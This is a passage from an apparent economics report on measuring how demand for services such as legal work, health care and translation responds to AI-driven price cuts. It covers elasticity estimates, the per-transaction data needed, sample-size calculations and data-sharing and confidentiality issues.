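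Demand for cloud computing has been studied for longer. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, found that demand for buying or renting servers hardly responded to price, while demand for public cloud services was modestly elastic. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, report that paper's cloud estimate as 1.2, for Amazon's service in 2013. They also cite two recent studies with lower figures, one of about 0.5 and one with averages from 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of virtual machines. Demand may have become less elastic as the market matured, but the studies differ too much in method to establish that.

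### How firms substitute between technology and labour

When AI becomes cheaper, a firm may use more of it and fewer hours of labour, even if its own sales don't change. A cross-price elasticity measures this as the percentage change in the use of one input when the price of another rises by one percent. Bontadini and colleagues estimate such elasticities for nine industries in 12 countries, comparing average annual changes over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They exclude the information and communication industry, which includes software producers. In this table, a positive number means firms use more of the row's input when the column's input becomes more expensive.

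| Use of | Price of ICT | Price of other tangible capital | Price of intangibles | Price of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT (software, computers, communications equipment) | −0.58 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Other tangible capital | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Intangibles other than software | 0.07 | 0.21 | −0.68 | 0.40 |
| Labour | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.15 |

A 10 percent fall in the price of ICT reduces labour use by only about 0.2 percent, partly because ICT makes up just 4 percent of costs. Dividing the cross-price elasticity by that cost share gives the Allen elasticity, which is 0.36 before rounding.

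These figures hold the firm's output constant, but cheaper ICT also lowers its costs. If the firm passes on the whole saving, the effect of the ICT price on the use of labour becomes

ICT's cost share × (0.36 − elasticity of demand for the firm's product)

A fall in the ICT price therefore increases the use of labour if the elasticity of demand for the product is above 0.36. The threshold is 1 in Bessen's formula, where each unit of output needs proportionally less labour.

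The paper predicts how total costs divide between two inputs using the Morishima elasticity, which measures how the ratio of the two inputs responds to the price of one of them. The estimates are all below 1, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. The elasticity between ICT and labour is 0.59 when the ICT price changes. If ICT becomes 10 percent cheaper, firms use about 6 percent more of it relative to labour, so spending on ICT falls about 4 percent relative to spending on labour.

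The bias formula applies here too, since the estimates come from shares of spending. In the data, the price of ICT fell by 0.6 percent a year from 2011 to 2019, which probably leaves out much of the improvement in quality. If the true fall was three times as fast throughout, and the other prices are right, the estimated elasticity of 0.59 should be 0.86. That is still below 1, so the finding that the elasticity is below 1 is more reliable than the exact estimate. But the regressions use no instrument, and the data end before firms had generative AI. The paper warns that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which would change the elasticities.

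### Estimates for services that AI is changing

The best evidence is for health care and comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. From 1974 to 1982, researchers at the RAND Corporation randomly assigned about 5,800 Americans at six sites to insurance plans. Some plans made care free, and others charged patients 25, 50 or 95 percent of their bills up to an annual limit. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*, by Willard Manning, Joseph Newhouse and colleagues (1987), reports that people with free care spent about 45 percent more than those in the 95 percent plan, and estimates the elasticity at about 0.2.

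Zero has no logarithm, so when a price falls to zero, one way to calculate an elasticity is to divide each change by the average of its two end points. Spending rose from 100 to 145, or 37 percent of the midpoint, and the price fell by 200 percent of its midpoint, which gives a ratio of 0.18. The families received payments so that no plan left them worse off, which removed most of the income effect. But more people refused or left the expensive plans than the free one, which weakens the comparison. Very sick patients also soon reached the annual limit and paid nothing more, whatever their plan.

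More recent figures are somewhat higher. In *Health Care Demand Elasticities by Type of Service* (2017), Randall Ellis and colleagues used data from 73 American employers for 2008 to 2014. Their instrument for what each patient paid was the average share of costs that members of the same plan paid in the same month. The overall elasticity was 0.44, with 0.29 for MRI scans and only 0.02 for preventive visits. The MRI figure suggests that if AI made reading scans cheaper, total spending on scans would fall, provided that patients paid the lower price and doctors ordered scans as before.

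For legal services, the closest thing to an experiment is the UK government's introduction in July 2013 of fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims, which had been free. The UK Supreme Court put the lasting fall in claims at 66 to 70 percent when it struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The midpoint method gives an elasticity of about 0.5, but this number means little because the method counts any new fee on a free service as a 200 percent increase, whether the fee is £10 or £1,200. The case shows that price can keep many people from pursuing legal claims, but not how many more contracts businesses would have reviewed if each review had cost half as much.

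John Horton's *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* reports an experiment in which an online marketplace for freelance work randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to job advertisements. Employers who faced a minimum made slightly fewer hires but bought far fewer hours. They also hired more productive workers, who could finish the same job in less time. An elasticity based on hours would therefore overstate the fall in work done because, like an hourly-rate index, it ignores differences in productivity.

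There don't appear to be comparable estimates for translation or tutoring. Translation should be one of the easier services to study, because suppliers charge by the word and could vary the rate at random. Zhang and colleagues give no separate price effect for AI models used in translation, because their single instrument couldn't identify a different effect for each of the twelve uses they studied. They assumed the same effect for all twelve. The recent trials of AI tutors randomised access rather than price, so they can't be used to estimate an elasticity. Students in the Tennessee trial seldom used the tutor they had access to, which suggests that a lower price alone might not increase its use much.

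| Service | Design | Period | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care, US | Randomised prices (RAND) | 1974–1982 | 0.2 |
| Health care, Japan | Change in patients' share at age 70 (Shigeoka) | Published 2014 | About 0.2 |
| Health care, US | Instrument (Ellis and colleagues) | 2008–2014 | 0.44; MRI 0.29 |
| Employment tribunals, UK | New fee | 2013 | About 0.5, from a zero price |
| Freelance work | Randomised minimum wages (Horton) | Published 2025 | Small for hires, large for hours |
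| Public cloud | Market data (Jiang and colleagues) | 2013 | 1.2 |
| Open-source AI models, by host | Price differences for the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | 2025 | 1.11 |
| AI models, by version | Several methods (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024–2026 | About 0.7 to 2 |
| Translation, tutoring | None of similar quality | – | – |

The closest available estimates for software are those for cloud services and AI models, but they cover inputs that programmers buy. A company that wants a custom accounting system pays mainly for programmers' time, and its demand for such systems could be much more or much less elastic than its demand for tokens.

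### From small price changes to large ones

Most elasticity estimates come from price changes of a few percent, while AI may cut the price of some services by half or more. An estimate is reliable only over the range of prices in the data. Hull and Sattath point out that elasticity changes along a straight demand curve. The table compares a straight demand curve with one that has constant elasticity. Both start with an elasticity of 1.2 and with quantity and spending at 100.

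| Price cut | Quantity, constant elasticity | Quantity, straight line | Spending, constant elasticity | Spending, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 106 | 106 | 101 | 101 |
| 40% | 185 | 148 | 111 | 89 |
| 90% | 1,585 | 208 | 158 | 21 |

No realistic data set could distinguish the two curves after a 5 percent price cut, but after a 40 percent cut, spending falls on the straight line and rises on the other curve. On the straight line, the elasticity drops below 1 once the price has fallen by more than about 8 percent. Bessen's history of cotton cloth gives a reason to take the straight line seriously, because demand became less elastic as cloth got cheaper.

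Fixed costs can make demand respond more strongly to large price cuts than to small ones. MIT FutureTech describes research by Danial Lashkari and coauthors on the up-front costs of adopting AI, such as adapting a model to a company's own data. Suppose a company pays $60 each for 200 contract reviews a year, and switching to an AI service would cost $10,000 to set up. If the company wants to recover that cost within a year, it won't switch until the price of an AI review falls to $10. Cutting the price from $30 to $15 would have no effect on this company, but a further cut to $9 would lead it to switch all 200 reviews.

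Simulations that extend relationships estimated from small samples too far can produce impossible results. When Bontadini and colleagues assume that ICT prices fall 10 percent a year, compared with 0.6 percent in their data, ICT's share of costs reaches zero within 30 years, which would mean that firms pay nothing for ICT while using more of it than ever. Their prediction that labour's share of costs would rise is more plausible over the first few years than over the whole period.

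A price change that affects everyone can also have a larger effect per person than one that affects only a few people. The RAND experiment had too few participants at each site to lead hospitals to expand or buy new equipment. *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance* (Finkelstein 2007) studied the introduction of Medicare in 1965, which lowered the price of hospital care for nearly all older Americans at once. Hospital spending rose more than six times as much as evidence from individual patients would have predicted, and new hospitals opened. Similarly, if AI made legal advice cheap for everyone, new kinds of law firm could appear, offering services that an experiment with a few hundred clients could not have included.

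## The data needed to estimate demand for services

Nobody has the data needed for a good estimate of how demand for translation or contract review responds to price. In April 2026, Alex Imas called in MIT Technology Review for a "Manhattan Project" to collect price and demand data across the economy. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, found other economists who shared this urgency, because official figures record changes in jobs but not their causes.

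Several projects have started or reported results since then, but most measure jobs. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched three dashboards, one of which tracks employment each month using records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers (*AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Economists at Ramp linked customers' spending to workforce records for more than 21,000 firms. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that employment grew 10 percent over two years at firms that invested heavily in AI. In November, *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with workers to list the tasks in each occupation.

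*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) makes eleven recommendations for better American data. They cover AI use, hiring and new businesses, but not the prices of services or the amounts people buy. Researchers could use the recommended data to find out whether a law firm hired fewer junior lawyers after adopting AI, but not whether its clients ordered more contract reviews when the fee fell.

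### What supermarket scanners made possible

Demand for breakfast cereal is much easier to study than demand for legal advice, because supermarket tills record a barcode, a price and a quantity at every sale. The barcode refers to the same product in every shop. Suppose one chain cuts the price of a cereal by 18 percent and sells 65 percent more of it, while sales at other chains don't change. The log of the price falls by 0.2 and the log of the quantity rises by 0.5, so the chain's elasticity is 2.5.

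Scanner data also help price statisticians. The data record quantities along with prices, so statisticians can weight an index by current spending, and they include a new product from its first week on sale. Statistical agencies in Australia and the Netherlands, among others, use scanner data in their consumer price indexes. Researchers estimating demand still need price changes that demand didn't cause, because retail chains choose when to offer discounts.

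A law firm's invoice might read "professional services, March, $4,200". Even when two firms list a contract review, one may check for missing clauses while the other also negotiates changes. Shops adopted barcodes to speed up their tills and track stock, and economists got sales data as a by-product. Law firms have no similar reason to describe their work in the same terms as their competitors.

Billing codes are the nearest equivalent to barcodes for services. American doctors use standard procedure codes when they claim payment from insurers, and many large companies require their law firms to bill electronically with standard task codes. The medical codes are more like barcodes because they usually identify a completed procedure. The legal codes identify what a lawyer was doing during each block of time, such as drafting or research, so, like hourly rates, they don't show what service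 the client received.

### A minimum record for one sale

A researcher who wanted to estimate demand for contract reviews would need at least nine pieces of information about each one.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Coded identity, industry, size or income | A change in who is buying looks like a response to price |
| Seller | Coded identity, industry | Switching between suppliers looks like growth or decline in the whole market |
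| Job specification | 20-page supply agreement, 40 checks, two days | The price index compares different jobs |
| Price paid | $90 after discount | The index follows list prices |
| Hours | Seller 1.5, buyer 0.5 | Nobody can link demand to employment or count the buyer's checking time |
| AI use | AI drafted comments, a lawyer checked them | Nobody can tell whether AI caused the price change |
| Quality or outcome | No missed clause found within a year | A worse review looks like a cheaper one |
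| Date | Quoted March 3, delivered March 5 | Short-run and long-run responses get mixed up |
| Quotes refused | $120 quote declined, work done in-house | Nobody knows how many buyers a higher price puts off |

Of the data needed to estimate demand, ordinary business records are most likely to lack the quotes that clients declined. Suppose a firm quotes $100 to 200 clients, of whom 160 accept, and $120 to another 50, of whom 30 accept. The acceptance rate falls from 80 to 60 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6. A researcher with only the invoices would see 160 sales at $100 and 30 at $120, and would estimate an elasticity of 9.2.

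The record should also show what the buyer did after refusing. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person with a legal claim who can hire a lawyer, file without one or drop the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80 percent of cases, while people without a lawyer win 40 percent and put $1,600 worth of effort into drafting. Filing without a lawyer is then the best choice for claims between $4,000 and $8,500. If AI halves the drafting effort, that range widens to $2,000 to $10,500. Some people with larger claims stop hiring lawyers, and some with smaller claims file cases they would otherwise have dropped. Law firms' records reflect only the first group, and the prices in those records don't change.

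Something like this may be happening in American federal courts. The share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades. Zhang, Esposito and Yang estimate that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, or by 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. Household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, so many of the new filers may be people who would never have hired a lawyer. Court records can't confirm this because they don't include the claims people dropped or the lawyers' quotes they turned down.

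The same paper shows why the record should include both the job and the hours spent on it. The largest American law firms' revenue grew 13 percent in 2025, while their billable hours were nearly flat. The price of a legal job rose by about 13 percent if lawyers finished as much work per hour as before, but fell by about 6 percent if AI helped them finish 20 percent more.

A third possibility is that the mix of clients changed. In the paper's model, a premium law firm that doesn't use AI charges its cost plus 1/λ, where λ is the average price sensitivity of its work. Suppose an hour costs the firm $300, and half of its work has a λ of 0.005 per dollar and half has a λ of 0.01. The average is 0.0075, so the firm adds $133 and charges $433. Cheaper rivals then use AI to win much of the price-sensitive work, leaving it only a fifth of the firm's work. The average λ falls to 0.006 and the price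 rises to $467. The firm charges 8 percent more and sells less, but the clients who left did so because their alternatives improved. Without the buyer and job fields, a researcher would probably attribute the lost sales to the higher price.

The data should also include buyers' incomes, because the effect of rising incomes can be mistaken for a response to lower fees. Fortune (2026) reports that Imas cites research attributing more than 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to income effects.

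Asking a firm whether it uses AI is a poor substitute for recording AI use on each job. Zhang, Esposito and Yang point out that a client may allow AI on one legal matter and forbid it on another, and Goldschlag notes that workers may not realise their software contains AI. Firms' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10 to 17 percent. A record of which steps AI performed and which a person checked would stay useful even after every firm reports using AI.

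### Where the records could come from

Existing sources each contain part of this record.

| Source | Coverage | Information on quality | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and legal e-billing | Mostly large clients; hours, rates and task codes | Little beyond disputed bills | Needs consent from clients or billing companies; strict confidentiality |
| Payment-card and expense data | Many firms; supplier, amount and date | None | Payment companies decide |
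| Freelance platforms | Online work; job descriptions, bids and often hours | Ratings and repeat hiring | Platforms decide, and can run experiments |
| Insurance claims | Insured medical care; procedures and prices | Diagnoses and later treatment | Established but slow |
| Procurement records | Government purchases | Some contract changes and performance reports | Often public |
| AI providers' usage logs | Users of one provider's AI | Retries and users' reactions | Providers decide |
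| Agency surveys | Representative samples of employers | Little | Secure research centres |

Freelance platforms come closest to having the full record. A buyer posts a description of the job, freelancers bid, and the platform keeps the losing bids as well as the winning one. It can also record jobs that nobody won and randomise fees. The weaknesses of platform data are that ratings cluster near the top of the scale and that buyers disappear from the data if they start doing the work with a chatbot. Goldschlag cites a study using Ramp data in which firms that relied on freelance marketplaces cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. A platform's data would show those firms leaving, but not why. Ramp's data show spending on both freelance marketplaces and AI, but not whether the firm got the same work done.

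Legal e-billing has much better information on hours, and it covers the kind of business client that rarely uses a freelance platform. Researchers could add up the time entries for each matter to get the cost of a finished job, if someone describes what the client received. National electronic invoicing would cover more businesses in less detail. Italy has required businesses to send most of their invoices through a government system since 2019, so the system records buyers, sellers, amounts and dates for much of the economy. The service descriptions are free text, which a language model might be able to sort into types of job when they are detailed enough.

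Expense data are available quickly but come from an unusual group of firms. In February 2026, 48 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while 18 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey said they used it. The definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to distort a price index. Suppose firms that use AI pay 20 percent less for legal work than a year ago and other firms pay the same. A simple average over Ramp's customers would show prices falling by 9.6 percent, when they fell by only 3.6 percent across the economy. Reweighting corrects this bias only if the AI users in Ramp's data resemble AI users elsewhere. Kharazian reports that the AI users in Ramp's data were already larger and faster-growing than other firms, and more likely to have venture capital.

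Insurance claims identify the patient, the provider and the procedure, and later claims give some idea of how well the treatment worked. Claims seldom record whether AI was used or which patients declined treatment because of the price. Procurement records often include a detailed specification and the number of bidders. But the government usually hires another bidder when it rejects a bid, so a losing bid isn't equivalent to a quote refused by a customer who then goes without the service. Published contract values can also be the maximum payable rather than the amount paid.

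AI providers' logs record what people do with a model. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Imas*, a study of Google's Gemini by Imas and coauthors found that people in many occupations used it for work, mostly alongside their own effort. Such logs don't contain the price the user's client paid. Even token use is hard to interpret. In their study of OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues report that tokens per request among coding agents rose from 41,000 to 118,000 between March and October 2026, but they couldn't establish how much of the increase was a response to price.

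Agency surveys represent all employers, including those that no payment company serves, but they are slow or lack detail. The US Annual Business Survey covers 300,000 to 850,000 firms, but its results on AI use are about two years old when published. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey reports within a month, but only 10 to 15 percent of sampled firms respond. The Census Bureau suppresses 28 percent of the survey's state-level figures, mainly to protect confidentiality. Agencies' price surveys describe a job and its price but don't track how many such jobs each client buys.

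Coyle and Poquiz want agencies to begin by collecting administrative or transaction data on the AI services that firms buy. These data would help trace AI through the economy, but estimating demand for contract reviews also requires data on the reviews themselves. The most practical approach is probably to take detailed records from platforms and billing systems and weight them with agency surveys.

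### How many sales a study needs

Suppose sellers set prices at random, so that the standard deviation of the log price is 0.2. Log demand also varies for reasons unrelated to price, with a standard deviation of 1. With n independent observations, the standard error of the estimated elasticity is

standard error = 1 / (0.2 × √n)

A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires 2,500 observations. The 95 percent interval is then about ±0.2, so an estimate of 1.2 would barely rule out an elasticity of 1.

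The required number grows quickly if prices vary less or demand is noisier.

| Standard deviation of log price | Standard deviation of other variation in log demand | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 625 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 40,000 |

Firms usually prefer to test small price changes, but these require more data to estimate demand equally precisely. A price spread of about 5 percent takes 16 times as many observations as a spread of about 20 percent.

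Repeated purchases by the same buyer provide less information than purchases by different buyers. Suppose each buyer makes ten purchases at one randomly chosen price, and the unexplained part of demand has a correlation of 0.3 between purchases by the same buyer. The number of purchases required rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, from 2,500 to 9,250, made by 925 buyers. Drawing a new price for every purchase would avoid most of this increase, but buyers might notice and wait for a low price.

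The calculation assumes that every observation has a positive quantity. For single jobs, it is easier to analyse whether each client accepts a quote. The 1 in the formula then becomes √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of clients who accept. The study again needs 2,500 quotes if half of clients accept, 625 if 80 percent accept, and 22,500 if 10 percent accept.

Existing price surveys are too small for this purpose. Ireland's survey covers about 90 service prices in each industry division. Even if the agency also recorded quantities, and firms varied their prices at random by this much, 90 observations would give a standard error of 0.53. The 95% confidence interval would be about ±1, wide enough to include both large job losses and large job gains.

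These numbers apply to one firm's own customers. To estimate the whole market's response, researchers would have to change the price that every client in an area pays, for instance by offering vouchers for legal services in randomly chosen cities. Precision then depends more on the number of cities than on the number of clients. If log demand per person has a standard deviation of 0.2 across cities, and the vouchers create the same standard deviation in log prices, the study needs 100 cities.

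### Confidentiality and reasons to share

A detailed record can reveal a client's identity even without a name. "Review of a merger agreement between two listed drug companies, March 2026" might describe only one transaction. Agencies can use broader categories, but if they group all merger work together, the average price will change whenever the mix of mergers does. Agencies would usually do better to keep the detailed records in a secure facility, let approved researchers analyze them there, and check the results before release. The United States already gives researchers access to confidential business surveys this way.

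Companies are reluctant to share even anonymous records. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the views of 40 economists and other experts who discussed the problem at a working session in January 2025. A firm's chief economist may want to share data, but people at board level make the decision, and they want guarantees about anonymity, security and intellectual property. They also worry that someone will trace a finding back to the firm and compare it with the firm's financial reports. Some participants said that firms had become less willing to share data.

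The firms that agree to share their data may not be typical. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI keep their data private, published research will understate the harm AI does to employment. A law firm that passes its savings on to clients also has less reason to withhold its data than one that keeps the savings. A demand study based on firms that volunteer their data could then overestimate how much fees have fallen.

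The session's participants suggested standard guidance for data-sharing agreements and a research centre that would hold several firms' data securely. The National Center for Data and Evidence that the economist Julia Lane has proposed could also host the data. According to IRIS (2024), a university research institute, a prototype exists for measuring the effects of federal research spending. A shared centre would let a second team check the first team's results, which is rarely possible when a company gives its data to one group.

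Collecting records from buyers may be easier than collecting them from sellers. A company that buys legal services would like to know whether it pays more than similar buyers, so an agency could offer it that comparison in return for its invoices. Law firms have less to gain from the comparison. However, sellers may use detailed price reports to coordinate. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that prices for ready-mixed concrete in Denmark rose 15 to 20 percent within a year after the competition authority began publishing actual prices. An agency should therefore publish averages over many sellers after a delay, and keep individual sellers' current prices confidential.

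### Quality benchmarks and continuity

Someone has to measure quality the same way every year, and much of the current evidence comes from organisations with other purposes. Zhu thanks Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, the Internet Archive, OpenRouter and LMArena for keeping the public records behind the AI price index, but none of them has a duty to continue. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, also built a test of legal agents. Vals AI, a separate testing company, ran that test in October 2026 and found that the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Zhang, Esposito and Yang disclose that they work for micro1, which publishes three of the legal benchmarks they cite.

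A separate tester helps, but the supplier still chooses what the test contains. A professional body could write the secret test jobs that an official index needs, and an independent laboratory could run them. Grading 2,000 jobs a month at $50 each would cost $1.2 million a year for a single service. An agency could reduce this by grading fewer jobs each month and pooling several months of results, but it would notice changes later.

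Private data can also stop without warning. Goldschlag points out that a firm may decide at any time that publishing statistics no longer pays. An agency that depends on a private source should have a contract that guarantees several years of data and at least a year's notice before the data end. During that year, it could collect data from the old and new sources side by side. If the old source showed fees falling 10 percent and the new one showed them falling 4 percent over the same months, the agency would know that part of any slowdown in the decline after the switch came from the change of source. Without that overlap, it couldn't separate a real slowdown from the effect of changing sources.

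Public funding does not guarantee continuity either. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked the resources, and it reduced its samples elsewhere. That summer it also discontinued about 350 producer price indexes. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request proposed cutting the bureau's funding by about 8 percent. Households have also become less willing to answer surveys. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the response rate of the main US employment survey has fallen over the past decade.

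A new programme for service prices would compete with existing statistical programmes for staff and money. Goldschlag argues that most of the infrastructure for measuring AI's effects already exists and needs only targeted investment. That seems right for employment, because states already hold wage records for nearly all workers. The argument is less convincing for demand, because no government office holds comparable records of what clients bought, what they turned down and how good the work was.

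### A few services or the whole economy

Estimating demand for one service every quarter, with 2,500 quotes per estimate, would require 10,000 quotes a year. Ten services would require 100,000, and 200 services would require 2 million. The US producer price survey collects about 600,000 prices a year, or 50,000 a month. Ten services therefore look feasible if most of the records come automatically from billing systems. Covering 200 would be a much larger undertaking than the existing survey, especially since each service also needs a job specification and a quality test.

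Starting small would also let an agency correct mistakes cheaply. After six months, it might discover that clients interpret "refused quote" in several ways, or that firms sometimes forget to record AI use. Translation, routine contract review and bookkeeping are good candidates because their units are fairly clear and AI can already do part of the work. For comparison, the agency should also include a service that AI has barely changed, such as plumbing repairs. If demand for plumbing grows as quickly as demand for translation, rising incomes may explain more of the growth in demand for translation than lower translation prices do.

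The case for covering the whole economy is that nobody knows in advance which services will matter. A Brookings review of research on AI and jobs warns of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. Digital work with clear units is easy to measure, and its customers may be unusually quick to switch. An elasticity for translation is a poor guide to demand for therapy or legal representation. A programme limited to a few services would also lose track of buyers who move outside them, for example when a company replaces its law firm with software.

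Data on the buyer, seller, price and date of each transaction are useful across the whole economy because they show spending moving between industries. Payment systems or electronic invoices already contain these data. Job specifications, quality, AI use and refused quotes cost much more to collect, so an agency should begin with a few services. It should choose some for their importance and draw others at random from the wider spending data, including services that are awkward to measure. The random group would show whether the services that are easy to measure give a misleading picture, and the agency could replace some of the services in this group each year.
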